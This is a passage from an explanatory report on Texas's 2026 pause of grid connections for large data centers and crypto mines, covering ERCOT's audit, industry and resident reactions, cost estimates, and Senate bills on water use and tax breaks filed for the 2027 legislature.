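EIA called Abbott's action a moratorium in its September notice, and the Texas Tribune described it as a halt in *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them* (Cobler, 2026). Some lawyers object that the state never banned development. Abbott's announcement doesn't contain the word "moratorium", and ERCOT calls its own action a pause.

On August 3, ERCOT stopped issuing approvals to energize for data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more. This had the same effect on new connections as a temporary moratorium. The pause would last 136 days, until the December 17 meeting. By August 20, ERCOT had counted 17 sites that lacked only this approval. They plan to reach a combined 6,608 MW over five years.

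But factories and other large loads could still get ERCOT's approval, and medium data centers could still connect through their utilities. The medium data centers and mines on file in April totaled 8,766 MW, more than the 17 large sites that were waiting. Abbott's order covered access to the grid, so it did not prohibit developers from buying land or putting up buildings.

The lawyers' distinction is useful, but the pause was not limited to grid connections. Rains (2026) reported in *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* that Texas environmental regulators had also stopped reviewing data center permits and had resumed by mid-November. The pause can fairly be described as "a temporary moratorium on new grid connections for large data centers and mines", but "a moratorium on data centers" is too broad.

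The pause may also have slightly reduced load in the record weeks. Most of the 1.7 GW of new large loads that ERCOT expected by September had not arrived by late July. Sites that still needed approval on August 3 could not start that month, but sites already approved could keep adding computers.

### What developers, utilities and residents want

Many developers publicly supported the audit. Skybox Datacenters and the bitcoin miner Mara were among the companies that promised to meet the governor's standards (Patel, 2026, *More Data Center Operators Commit to Abbott's Texas Standards*). Power companies endorsed Batch Zero. A developer with contracts and financing has good reason to welcome a check that removes weaker competitors for the same lines.

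BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, estimated that the audit could delay 49.8 GW of data centers and cost projects up to $15 billion, or at most about $300,000 per megawatt (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). The 17 sites waiting only for ERCOT's approval make up 13% of the 49.8 GW, so most of that capacity belongs to projects that still had other steps to complete.

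Policy watchers doubted that an audit with so few details and so much industry support would do much to slow data centers, Cobler (2026) reported in *Texas’ data center audit lacks specifics amid industry support*. In October, *Texas Crackdown on Data Centers is Limited* (Martinez and Ford, 2026) contrasted the increasingly tough language of Abbott and Attorney General Ken Paxton with the limits of the state's action. The September standards support these doubts, since the PUCT made it cheaper to reserve power while the audit was still under way. But the audit can disqualify projects, which a fee alone would not do.

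Foxhall, Mahajan and Ford (2026), in *A data center boom is coming to Texas. See where they’re going*, counted at least 248 planned projects and reported residents' fears of higher bills and a less reliable grid. Industry representatives replied that the projects would bring large economic gains. A study covered by Cobler (2026), in *Texas data centers to generate $5.1B in local tax revenue*, partly supports this claim. It projects $5.1 billion a year in local taxes by 2028, but also finds that data centers will keep billions more through tax breaks.

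Joshua Rhodes, the University of Texas researcher, told The Dallas Focal that the grid can grow but quadrupling it within five years is unrealistic. A fourfold increase would come close to the 368 GW in ERCOT's April forecast, which ERCOT considered too high. Rhodes wanted the audit to show how companies planned to cool their sites, win local support and pay for new lines.

### Bills for the 2027 legislature

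Lawmakers had begun filing bills by November. Senator Charles Perry's Senate Bill 338 would close the gap in the community review by making its rules on water, reporting and nuisance a condition of connecting to the grid. The Gilmer Mirror's *Senator Charles Perry Files Legislation to Protect Texas Water Resources* (2026) carries Perry's announcement, which describes these main provisions:

- New data centers would have to use closed-loop cooling, which recirculates water, or something equally efficient, or else draw on alternative sources such as brackish water.
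- Developers would disclose expected water use, and operators would report actual use each year.
- The PUCT could set statewide standards for noise, light and distance from neighbors.
- Local property tax breaks could cover no more than half of a site's market value.

PUCT testimony at a September hearing gave lawmakers reasons for the first two. Data centers with traditional evaporative cooling use about 3.8 times as much water for cooling as those with closed loops. The PUCT had surveyed 377 data centers about water, but only 155 (41%) answered on time. Large projects should respond better to ERCOT's audit because they risk disqualification.

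Perry and 15 joint authors, including two senators-elect, make up 16 of the Senate's 31 members, a bare majority. Only one of the 15 is a Democrat. Another bill by one of the joint authors, Senator Joan Huffman, would repeal the state's tax exemptions for data centers. She cited a growing and "unsustainable" loss of revenue, according to KRIS 6 News' *Senator Joan Huffman files legislation that would repeal tax exemptions* (2026). Her bill would make data centers more expensive to build in Texas but wouldn't change how ERCOT decides which ones may connect.

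The November election also changed who will make these decisions. Walden (2026) reported in *Texas Democrats promised to rein in data centers* that Democrats won a majority of the state's leadership positions after promising to rein in data centers. Abbott is leaving office, so a new governor will decide whether to keep, tighten or drop the August directive, possibly before ERCOT delivers the Batch Zero results in April.
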